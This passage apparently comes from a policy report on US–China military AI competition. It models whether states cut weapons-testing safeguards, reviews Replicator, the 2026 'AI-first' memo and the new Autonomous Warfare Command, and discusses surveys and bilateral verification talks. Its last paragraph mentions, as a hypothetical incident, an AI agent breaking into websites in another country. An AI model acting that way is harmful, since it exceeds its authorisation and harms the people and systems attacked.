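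Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Just above that level, the state that is behind can wait. Reducing the risk from slightly above 17 per cent to slightly below it therefore makes the whole race more dangerous. Safety research is still worthwhile because larger improvements help, but a small improvement may mainly lead a state to deploy.

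In all of these models, each state correctly predicts how careful its rival will be in a given situation, even if it does not know the rival's capability. The models therefore leave out the possibility that a state misjudges the gap in safeguards.

### An illustrative calculation

A simpler calculation can include a mistaken belief. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to us if we win and 0.5 if the rival does, and an accident by either side is worth 0. If we keep our safeguards, we have a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if we win, a 5 per cent risk of an accident. If we cut them, those figures rise to 70 and 20 per cent. We believe that the rival, if it wins, will have an accident with probability *q*.

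- Keeping safeguards is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.475 + 0.25(1 − *q*).
- Cutting them is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.56 + 0.15(1 − *q*).

Cutting is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.15. If cutting raises our chance of winning to only 60 per cent, it is worth 0.48 + 0.2(1 − *q*) and is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.9.

| Believed accident risk of the rival | Keep | Cut, 70% chance of winning | Cut, 60% chance of winning |
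| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| 0.15 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.580 |
| 0.95 | 0.488 | 0.568 | 0.490 |

The right decision can depend on both what officials believe about the rival and how much time safeguards actually take. If cutting safeguards gains only ten percentage points, even a rival with a 50 per cent accident risk does not justify cutting them. A government can measure its own delays, but it can mostly only guess at *q*. An official who wants to relax a safeguard should therefore first find out how much time it takes.

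The result also depends on how bad losing is. If we valued a safe win by the rival at 0, cutting safeguards would be the better choice in both versions, whatever we believed about *q*. A government that regards any lead by its rival as a catastrophe would therefore rush even if the rival were careful.

### When both sides reason this way

So far we have assumed that the rival's choice is fixed and that its carelessness makes it more dangerous but not faster. Now suppose the rival can also choose whether to keep or cut its safeguards. If both sides make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one side cuts its safeguards, that side has a 70 per cent chance of winning. The table shows what each combination is worth to us.

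| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We keep | 0.713 | 0.565 |
| We cut | 0.703 | 0.600 |

Each side does best to keep its safeguards if its rival keeps them and to cut them if its rival cuts. Both sides are better off if both keep their safeguards, and the chance of an accident is then 5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if both cut them. But each side should keep its safeguards only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the other will. If cutting gained only ten points, keeping them would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

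*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds similar situations in a model of whether states should pause work on superintelligence. In "trust", each side wants to pause only if the other does. In "safe harmony", both pause regardless. In "preemption", both race because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly equal.

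Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But its formula for security counts only how far a state's capability exceeds its rival's and leaves out accidents, so slowing down for safety looks like a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a shared catastrophe and finds that even a larger one doesn't deter racing if the winner takes nearly everything.

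*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two companies. When they are tied, both pause unless their technology is too far ahead of what safety research can handle, in which case they race.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a country would gain by getting a system first. The pessimistic conclusions might apply to superintelligence, or to a system that could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces. They don't apply well to a better drone or targeting tool, because the side that gets it second still has a military. For most military AI, "trust" or "safe harmony" seems more realistic, so governments probably have more room to keep their safeguards than the word "race" suggests.

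### What a mistaken belief does

Suppose both sides are keeping their safeguards and the rival's accident risk is 0.05, but our officials believe it is 0.30. They calculate that keeping our safeguards is worth 0.65 and cutting them is worth 0.665, so they cut them. At first the mistake lowers our true value only slightly, from 0.713 to 0.703. But the rival's value falls from 0.713 to 0.565, and its best response is to cut its own safeguards. Both sides end up at 0.600, with four times the original risk of an accident.

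The rival's accident risk is now 0.20, above the 0.15 that would have justified cutting safeguards. Our officials can cite this risk as proof that their decision was right, although the decision caused it.

We also lose by trusting the rival too much. If the rival has already cut its safeguards and we keep ours because we think it is careful, we get 0.565 instead of 0.600. This loss of 0.035 is larger than the 0.01 we lose from unjustified suspicion before the rival reacts, which helps to explain why cautious officials might prefer to assume the worst. But the loss from suspicion grows to about 0.11 once the rival reacts.

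The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

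That mistake was about the number of missiles, not safeguards, and the figures show faster building rather than skipped tests. A mistake about a rival's safeguards could last longer, because spy planes and satellites can photograph missile sites but not test records.

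## Evidence on whether perceptions of the rival drive deployment

American and Chinese officials often mention the other country when they explain why they need military AI quickly. They may believe that the rival is ahead or catching up, that it is less careful, or both. Only the belief that the rival is less careful is a perceived safeguards gap, and the two beliefs support different conclusions. An official who thinks the PLA has more drones than the Pentagon but tests them well has a reason to buy drones and no particular reason to cut testing. An official who thinks the PLA is careless but years behind has little reason to hurry.

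A stated reason may also not be the real one. A speech shows how an official justified a decision, but the official might have made the same decision without that reason.

### Replicator and China's advantage in numbers

On 28 August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose in combat) within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass" (Bertuca, 2023, *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems*). By mass, the Pentagon meant more ships, missiles and forces, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). In a second speech, nine days after the announcement, Hicks said small, cheap drones could help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor.

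The Pentagon wanted autonomous drones to make up for having fewer ships and missiles than China. The perceived gap was in those numbers rather than in AI, so the Pentagon would have had the same reason to buy the drones if the PLA had no military AI.

Hicks promised to develop and field the drones in line with the Pentagon's "responsible and ethical approach" and called the department a world leader in this area, according to Washington Technology's *DOD looks to counter China by accelerating drone acquisition, production* (2023). She did not cite Chinese carelessness as a reason to hurry.

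The fullest account of the decision is *Move Fast and Scale*, which Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, published almost three years after the launch. They write that the PLA's rapid advance created the urgency, but that the project was also meant to force wider change in how the Pentagon buys technology. In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that Hicks pick one ambitious project for that purpose, an idea she first presented as a "Trojan Horse". The two chose what the project would deliver only after that. Hicks soon thought of uncrewed systems because she had long believed that the armed forces neglected them.

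China still influenced what the Pentagon bought. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command had recently asked for such systems, and Hicks's team narrowed the project to drones that could help against the PLA in the near term. These choices are better causal evidence than the speeches because officials made them before they had to defend the initiative in public. However, the account comes from two people who want Replicator to look well founded.

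It also shows why the speeches are weak evidence. The team drafted a press release and answers to likely questions before it had settled the details, and asked intelligence experts which wording would best influence the PLA and allies. Hicks also wanted the announcement to spur industry, Congress and the Pentagon's own staff to act. Mentioning China helped with all of these aims, whether or not China was the main reason for the initiative.

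Hicks said Replicator saved time mostly on paperwork. Offices confirmed a requirement together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from one to the next, as they normally would. She denied that this repeated the "acquisition malpractice" of building fighter jets before their design was finished. Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says* reports that she later said the Pentagon had awarded some contracts three to four months after Congress provided the money, about 66 per cent faster than usual. That implies a usual wait of roughly 9 to 12 months, so faster contracting saved about six to eight months on those contracts.

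Outsiders could not check whether the Pentagon also made its safety reviews easier. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the Replicator initiative would probably speed up decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

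### How the Pentagon used its claim to be more responsible

Pentagon officials presented the United States as the more careful country in 2023 but did not conclude that it should relax its safeguards. *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence*, an op-ed setting out the department's position that year, cites its autonomy policy, its ethical principles and its promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Chinese diplomats had said they took the risks of AI seriously, and the op-ed's response is "Those are good words; actions matter more." It also calls on China to make its own "credible" and verifiable commitment on nuclear decisions.

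The op-ed also predicts that America will win the competition with China because of its values, "not in spite of" them, since they attract allies and technology companies. This contradicts the idea that safeguards are a handicap. The prediction may be too flattering to the Pentagon, but it shows that officials can perceive a safeguards gap and still want to keep their own safeguards.

The March 2026 remark about China's "lack of guardrails" is the clearest American statement citing Chinese carelessness as a reason to act, but it was anonymous and concerned cyberattacks, not weapons testing. The same person also mentioned "what's coming out of China", which sounds more like a worry about Chinese capabilities than about carelessness.

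### The "AI-first" memo and the fear of losing a lead

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It comes closer than Replicator to accepting weaker safeguards for the sake of speed. The memo ranks the risk of delay above the risk of "imperfect alignment" and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate when they inhibit rapid fielding. It tells staff to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war" and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth said separately that the Pentagon now treated barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

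Yet the memo does not name China or any other rival, and it contains nothing about how carefully a rival tests its AI. In it, the Department of War claims that the United States already has a "lead over our adversaries" and attributes the race to the accelerating pace of American commercial innovation. Its stated concern is therefore that the United States could lose its lead in capability. However, the memo has a classified annex that may mention China, and the memo's readers may have taken the Chinese threat for granted.

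The passage on responsible AI is also mostly about American disputes. Its objections to suppliers' limits, "utopian idealism" and models with ideological "tuning" do not depend on what the PLA does.

In 2023 the Pentagon regarded China as less responsible and promised to keep its own safeguards. By 2026 it had decided to accept more risk. No public evidence suggests that its opinion of Chinese safeguards became much worse during that time, so that opinion explains the change poorly. The new administration's views on regulation explain it better. The new administration also continued the core of Replicator, which suggests that the two administrations disagreed more about safeguards than about the need for drones.

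### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. His main example was the war in Ukraine, and he said its lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted to link troops directly with engineers and entrepreneurs so that they could improve equipment quickly. None of the reasons Vincent reports concerns China.

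A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its memo of 30 November sets these deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- 4 December 2026: tell the services to create career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's legal powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
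- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

According to the memo, the command's purpose is to build affordable uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange". For example, if a $20,000 drone forces an enemy to fire a $1 million missile, the side with the drone wins the exchange. That reasoning applies to Iran or Russia as much as to China.

Congress was already considering something similar. According to the National Law Review, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line. The committee would also give it authority over operational tests, so the organisation that wanted the drones could judge whether they worked. The president can create a command without new legislation, although the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army issued guidance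 with plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. It had presumably prepared this guidance earlier, so Hegseth was probably not the only one pushing for speed.

The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites adversaries' advances in AI as a possible reason for completely autonomous systems, but this reason, too, concerns adversaries' capabilities rather than their safeguards.

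### How Chinese officials describe the United States

Chinese officials also describe their rival as the less careful one. In March 2026, Jiang Bin called for human control of weapons in response to the Pentagon demand that led to the Anthropic dispute. A month earlier, at the A Coruña summit, Li Chijiang had told countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", a familiar Chinese criticism of Washington, according to Geopolitechs.

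In the same article, Jin Liang of Beijing Daily goes further and accuses the United States of avoiding international obligations. He says it does so to escape demands for transparency and keep room for "gray-zone" operations, which are hostile acts short of open war. On this view, the United States is the country with weaker safeguards, since it has the more advanced technology and also refuses binding limits.

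But these men do not argue that China should therefore test less or deploy sooner. Jiang and Li used the accusation to call for restraint, much as the Pentagon's op-ed did in 2023. When they and others explain China's own plans, they cite capability. Li said that China would develop military AI in line with "global trends in military transformation" and its security needs. Jin similarly argued that China is catching up and needs a free hand.

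Jin comes closest to arguing that a rival's perceived carelessness speeds up deployment when he says each country fears the other would cheat. But he uses this fear to explain why neither signed the declaration, and a country can refuse to sign without deploying anything faster.

Hicks and Sherman report that a few days after Replicator's launch, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", in which a presenter stood beside a hologram of Hicks. They took this as proof that Beijing was paying attention, but it does not show that the PLA sped anything up in response. The PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft may not have been a reaction to Replicator either, because Chinese specialists were already writing about tests for drone swarms before the launch.

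| Evidence | Belief about the rival's capability | Belief about the rival's safeguards | Conclusion drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator, 2023 | China has more ships, missiles and forces | Not given as a reason | Field thousands of drones quickly |
| Pentagon op-ed, 2023 | The two countries are competing | China has not matched American commitments | China should match them |
| "AI-first" memo, January 2026 | The United States leads and must stay ahead | None stated | Accept more risk |
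| Unnamed source, March 2026 | Worry about "what's coming out of China" | China lacks guardrails | Prepare AI tools for cyberattacks |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Drone warfare is advancing | None stated | Unify drone programmes by October 2027 |
| Li and Jin, February 2026 | The United States leads and China is catching up | Washington avoids limits and transparency | Call for American restraint and keep a free hand |

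No Chinese official seems to have published an account comparable to Hicks and Sherman's that explains how the PLA chose a particular system. The Chinese record therefore consists almost entirely of justifications and provides even less evidence about causes than the American one.

### Whether a rival's weapons change public opinion

In a survey experiment, researchers give different information to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. If the groups are large enough, the information is the likely cause of any difference in the answers. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to test causal claims that they can't test by studying speeches, though mostly about the general public.

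The early study is by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later advised Hicks on Replicator as a Pentagon official. Among American respondents given no extra information, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure, according to Charli Carpenter's critique in Duck of Minerva, *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Horowitz later said of his research that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

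"Go away" probably overstates the drop in opposition. Carpenter points out that about half of respondents still opposed the weapons when the questions presented them as necessary and effective. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, not a nationally representative one.

Carpenter's main objection is that Horowitz asked only leading questions that favoured the weapons, and never told respondents that the weapons might kill civilians or malfunction. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he wanted to find out how far support changes with context, because politicians and campaigners also frame the issue for the public. Carpenter is right that such questions can't establish what people think unprompted. But testing the claim about rivals requires measuring the effect of prompting, since an official who warns voters about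 Chinese drones is also prompting them. An experiment that warned of both rivals and malfunctions would be fairer, because voters may hear both warnings.

A Gallup poll almost ten years later found nearly the same starting point, with 48 per cent of Americans opposed to developing AI weapons and 39 per cent in favour. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them. Despite the headline, the question Axios describes was about "another country", so the poll doesn't show that China affects opinion more than other countries do.

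*Adopting AI* (2023) measured the effect of a more general sense of danger. Average support for autonomous weapons rose about 14 per cent, from 2.03 to 2.31 on the study's scale, in a scenario of high importance for US national security. The scenario did not single out a careless rival.

The kind of opponent may matter less than the existence of a threat. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between respondents who read about an aggressive state and those who read about a terrorist group. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries. Chinese respondents were more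 supportive overall. That may be a real difference in attitude, but people in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they oppose a weapon their army could want.

The result about targeting risk suggests that people care whether a weapon works properly. If learning that a weapon is unreliable makes people less willing to use it, a rival's recklessness should not automatically persuade them to accept an unreliable weapon of their own. But it still might, because none of these experiments told respondents that a rival was skipping tests.

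The survey results in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) fit the idea of a race better. In January 2026, the researchers surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. They had predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

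This was not an experiment, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People who think AI is very powerful might see it as both dangerous and militarily useful without thinking about a rival. Distrust of Russia could also reflect its invasion of Ukraine more than any opinion about how it tests AI. Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

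There is much less evidence about decision-makers. Carpenter's 2013 survey found that most military personnel opposed autonomous weapons, but it did not test whether news of a rival would change their minds. Public opinion probably had little direct influence on Replicator, because a small group planned it in private and announced it before most of the defence establishment knew.

### Ukraine, other wars, industry and budgets

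The Pentagon has rushed equipment into use before without facing a technologically advanced rival. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles because American soldiers were dying. The programme relied on proven technology and overlapped production, testing and fielding, and casualties were about 75 per cent lower than in the older Humvees, according to Hicks and Sherman. Drone attacks on American forces in recent years put similar pressure on Hegseth, and could explain much of his haste even without competition from China.

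The war in Ukraine is a good explanation for the choice of cheap drones. Hicks cited it in 2023, and Hegseth gave it far more weight in 2026. The added weight makes sense, because Ukraine, Russia and Iran were only starting to build drones on a large scale when Hicks launched Replicator. By 2026 they were routinely producing tens of thousands a month.

Defence companies profit from fear of China, and they encourage it. In a statement, David Norquist, a former deputy defence secretary who leads the National Defense Industrial Association, praised Replicator as a way to "deter and outpace China" and said American industry was ready to deliver. The association had hosted the conference where Hicks announced it. But lobbying does not explain Replicator's launch very well, because the team kept its plans secret to stop anyone from watering them down. One venture capitalist in defence technology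 compared the surprise to a "sucker punch", and several executives later complained anonymously to the press.

Industry seems closer to the decisions in 2026. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, was a guest at the speech in which Hegseth announced the new command. Hegseth also picked Luckey and Elon Musk to help direct a project on the future of warfare. This gives them a chance to influence policy, but it does not show that they led to the command's creation.

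The budget schedule probably explains Replicator's timing. Hicks saw the five-year plan starting in fiscal year 2025 as the Biden administration's last major chance to put much more money into autonomy. She needed to show Congress the technology was ready before that fiscal year began in October 2024. China's military growth doesn't easily explain why she acted in August 2023 instead of a year earlier, since she said China had been building a modern force for 20 years.

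These explanations don't rule out China as a factor. The most likely account of Replicator is that China's numerical advantage made the problem urgent, the war in Ukraine made cheap drones look like a credible answer, and the budget calendar determined the timing. The Autonomous Warfare Command seems to owe more to the war in Ukraine and to problems in the Pentagon's own drone programmes than to China.

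### What the missile gap adds

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a clear case of a false belief about a rival, but it is hard to say how much the belief added to the American build-up. The build-up continued for years after Americans discovered that they were ahead. Some of the later missiles may already have been on order because of the mistake. But if the false belief had been the only cause, the United States should have slowed down once it learned the truth. Budgets, military doctrine or fear of what the Soviet Union would build next must also have contributed.

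Since it was about numbers of weapons, the missile gap is closer to Replicator than to a safeguards gap.

### How strong the causal evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that fear of Chinese capabilities contributed to Replicator, because that fear appears in the requirements for the drones as well as in the speeches. The evidence that a perceived safeguards gap sped up any American or Chinese deployment is very weak. It consists mainly of one anonymous remark about cyber tools, and no public document shows that either country removed a test or review because it believed the other was careless.

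Public justifications would deserve little weight even if there were more of them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese carelessness drove a decision. Suppose also that officials would mention it 90 per cent of the time if it did, and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't, because it helps persuade Congress. Hearing them mention it should raise the observer's estimate only to 60 per cent, while hearing no mention of it should lower the estimate to 20 per cent.

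These numbers are invented, but they show why the omissions in Hegseth's public case matter. An official trying to persuade people to move faster has a motive to mention every good reason. The "AI-first" memo does not mention Chinese carelessness, which is some evidence that it was not an important reason. This evidence would be weaker if officials avoided the charge to protect talks with Beijing, or made it only in classified papers.

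### How to separate a cause from a justification

Internal documents written before a decision would be the most useful evidence. If a Pentagon paper assessed how the PLA tests drone swarms and recommended a shorter American test as a result, the Pentagon's view of PLA testing would probably be part of the cause. If the assessment appeared only after officials had shortened the test, it would look like a justification. In China, the equivalent would be a PLA paper on American safeguards written before the PLA changed its own trials.

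Researchers could also compare how much the Pentagon has shortened reviews for different weapons programmes. If beliefs about China drive deployment, the Pentagon would be expected to have shortened reviews most for weapons meant for the Pacific, and if the wars under way matter more, for weapons that troops need in the Middle East. But the Pentagon doesn't publish the dates of its reviews. Even if it had shortened them far more for Pacific weapons, that would not show whether officials feared China's capability or its carelessness.

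A survey experiment could separate the two beliefs directly by giving each group one of four descriptions of the same Chinese drone swarm.

| | China tests the swarm thoroughly | China barely tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China is about to field it | Group A | Group B |
| China is years from fielding it | Group C | Group D |

All respondents would then answer whether the United States should field its own swarm sooner, and whether it should skip a six-month safety test to do so. Comparing answers under A and B with those under C and D would show the effect of capability, and comparing answers under B and D with those under A and C would show the effect of carelessness. The question about skipping the test is essential because most existing surveys ask only whether people support the weapons. Researchers could also run a Chinese version about an American swarm.

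Such a study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 45 per cent. That is feasible with the public but not with senior officers. With 200 officers, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it might miss a smaller effect that still mattered.

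## Dialogue, shared test standards and verification

If the United States and China could check each other's safeguards, neither would have to guess how careful the other is. Academics and former officials from both countries have worked out detailed proposals, and the two governments began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to verify that a country is keeping a promise about military AI.

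### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A missile silo takes months to build, stays in one place and shows up in satellite photographs. In 2010, the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty that limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year to help check the numbers.

Counting drones doesn't show whether a person approves their attacks. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack without it in another, and a technician could switch a whole fleet between the two overnight. An inspector who found the approval step working one day would not know whether it still worked the next. He could learn more by testing the software or reading its code, but he might also learn which decoys fool it, and his own military could use that information.

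Colin Kahl, who led Pentagon policy under Biden, describes two problems with verification in a reply to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Software with military uses is likely to sit in civilian networks as well as military ones, so inspectors would have to search both. It is also extremely hard to tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI just by observing it. An inspection thorough enough to solve these problems could expose so many secrets that one or both countries would refuse it.

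Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who also replied to Sisson, adds that the human role in many systems is only formal or symbolic. So even a perfect record that an officer pressed "approve" before every strike would not show whether the officer had time to think.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

Diplomats call talks between academics, former officials and other private experts "track 2". The participants can speak more freely than diplomats, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

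One such group finished a white paper on testing military AI in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion. Its members were American, Chinese, Indian and European, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings had also included Russians, and the participants' backgrounds ranged from intelligence and diplomacy to computer science and law. They agreed on 22 practices, including these:

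- Test a system in conditions as close as possible to those of real operations.
- Specify when simulations will be used and how testers will check that they are realistic.
- Test the whole system as well as its parts.
- Look for new hazards before using a system in a new setting.
- Identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control.
- Publish some of the state's test processes.
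- Follow the precautionary principle until states have more experience with military AI.

Most of the technical practices would be familiar to testers in both countries. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic trials, and Chinese specialists have recommended testing components before combining them. The last two are more demanding. Publishing test processes would be a significant change for China. The group describes the precautionary principle as "caution, pause, and review" when effects are unknown or disputed. This is nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's 2026 position that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment.

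The paper is good evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on what careful testing involves, but it doesn't show that either military tests this way. The practices also don't specify the numbers that are hardest to set, such as how many trials a weapon needs and how many errors it may make.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. These glossaries could matter in a crisis. If a Chinese officer reported a "loss of control" over a drone, the Americans would need to know whether its radio had failed or its software had started choosing its own targets.

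Sisson, of Brookings, proposed that the two governments first agree on how to choose which dangers to address. They could rank possible crises by risk (probability multiplied by seriousness), count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest to military use. She acknowledged that all three methods are imperfect, partly because there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun suggested starting with technology that is nearly ready while watching for less mature systems that might suddenly come into use.

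### What the American and Chinese participants wanted

Kahl wanted practical steps that would be worth taking even if the two countries never agreed on verification. He suggested exchanging test principles, warning each other about exercises with AI-enabled forces, and agreeing on terms for different kinds of failure. He also proposed that both militaries require a person to authorise any use of weapons during routine peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighters intercept the other's aircraft.

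Sun also wanted advance notice and better records of errors, but he put more weight on politics. He argued that technical agreements would remain fragile without political trust and, eventually, international law. He wanted the major powers to agree on "red lines", categories of military AI that would be off limits, and to restrain what he saw as a growing arms race.

Sun was more specific about human control than the Chinese government has been. He wrote that a person must be in or on the loop when AI identifies targets in lethal operations, but that some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually operate without one. His rule would still allow software to select a target while an officer watched, but it would bring targeting software into the discussion, which China's five criteria for unacceptable weapons do not.

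The clearest disagreement is about how soon the two militaries should discuss details. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun recommended building on principles the governments had already accepted "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He cited the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust. Kahl sees much the same obstacles but thinks exchanging test procedures could help overcome them.

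Both positions are reasonable. If officers meet before they have permission to disclose anything, they will probably just read out prepared statements. But if they wait for trust, they may never meet, since neither side has much reason to trust an army it knows little about. Sun and Kahl wrote as individuals, so their differences may not match those between their governments.

### The official dialogue

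The two governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. Its first meeting took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the meeting.

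After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Discuss the risks and benefits of SI | Discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
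| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts are otherwise nearly identical, so the disagreement over the name probably matters little. The omissions in both texts are a bigger problem. According to the Greek site InfoCom, the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would exchange.

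The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue but stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported.

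Military AI does not seem to be clearly on the agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not report that he mentioned weapons. The officials who led the first meeting are responsible for economic policy, not defence. They could invite military officers to later meetings, but neither government has announced that it will.

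The leaders may have gone further than the dialogue. In his account of their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent described an agreement on military decisions in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human, Reuters reported. The second version would allow a ship's guns to fire automatically at an incoming missile, but the first might not. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

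The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each option would reveal

*Publishing policy* would be the simplest step. China could release the 56 articles of its 2022 test regulations, and outsiders would learn who approves a weapon and whether anyone can waive a test. The United States already publishes Directive 3000.09, but it could add the number of weapons that senior officials have reviewed and rejected. However, an enemy could exploit some published rules. For instance, if a rule required drones to return home when their radio link failed, the enemy would know to jam the radio. Publication also wouldn't show whether anyone follows the rules.

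*Exchanging test methods* would reveal somewhat more. Kahl suggests that the two sides share principles and documented processes, but not code. American testers could explain how they check a drone's response to decoys and ask how their Chinese counterparts do it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that such conversations often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He is writing about the most advanced civilian models, but the point should also apply to weapons. A tester who has run a trial can usually explain what went wrong, and those details are hard to invent.

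Sharing a list of the decoys used in a test is risky because it also shows which ones the test left out. Testers could reduce this risk by discussing an invented weapon. The exchange might still mislead, because a military could send its best testers to the meeting and then ignore them at home.

*Incident notification* could prevent an accident from becoming a war. Suppose a software fault causes a Chinese drone to fire on an American destroyer. If Beijing promptly sent a message explaining the fault, then grounded all drones of that type, the captain's superiors might be persuaded not to retaliate. Grounding the drones would be more convincing than the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim a malfunction but would be less willing to ground its drones.

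Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before such a channel could work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably appoint technical staff. As an example of a likely incident, he described an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. A military channel would also need reports from the armed forces, which may be more reluctant than companies to admit a fault.

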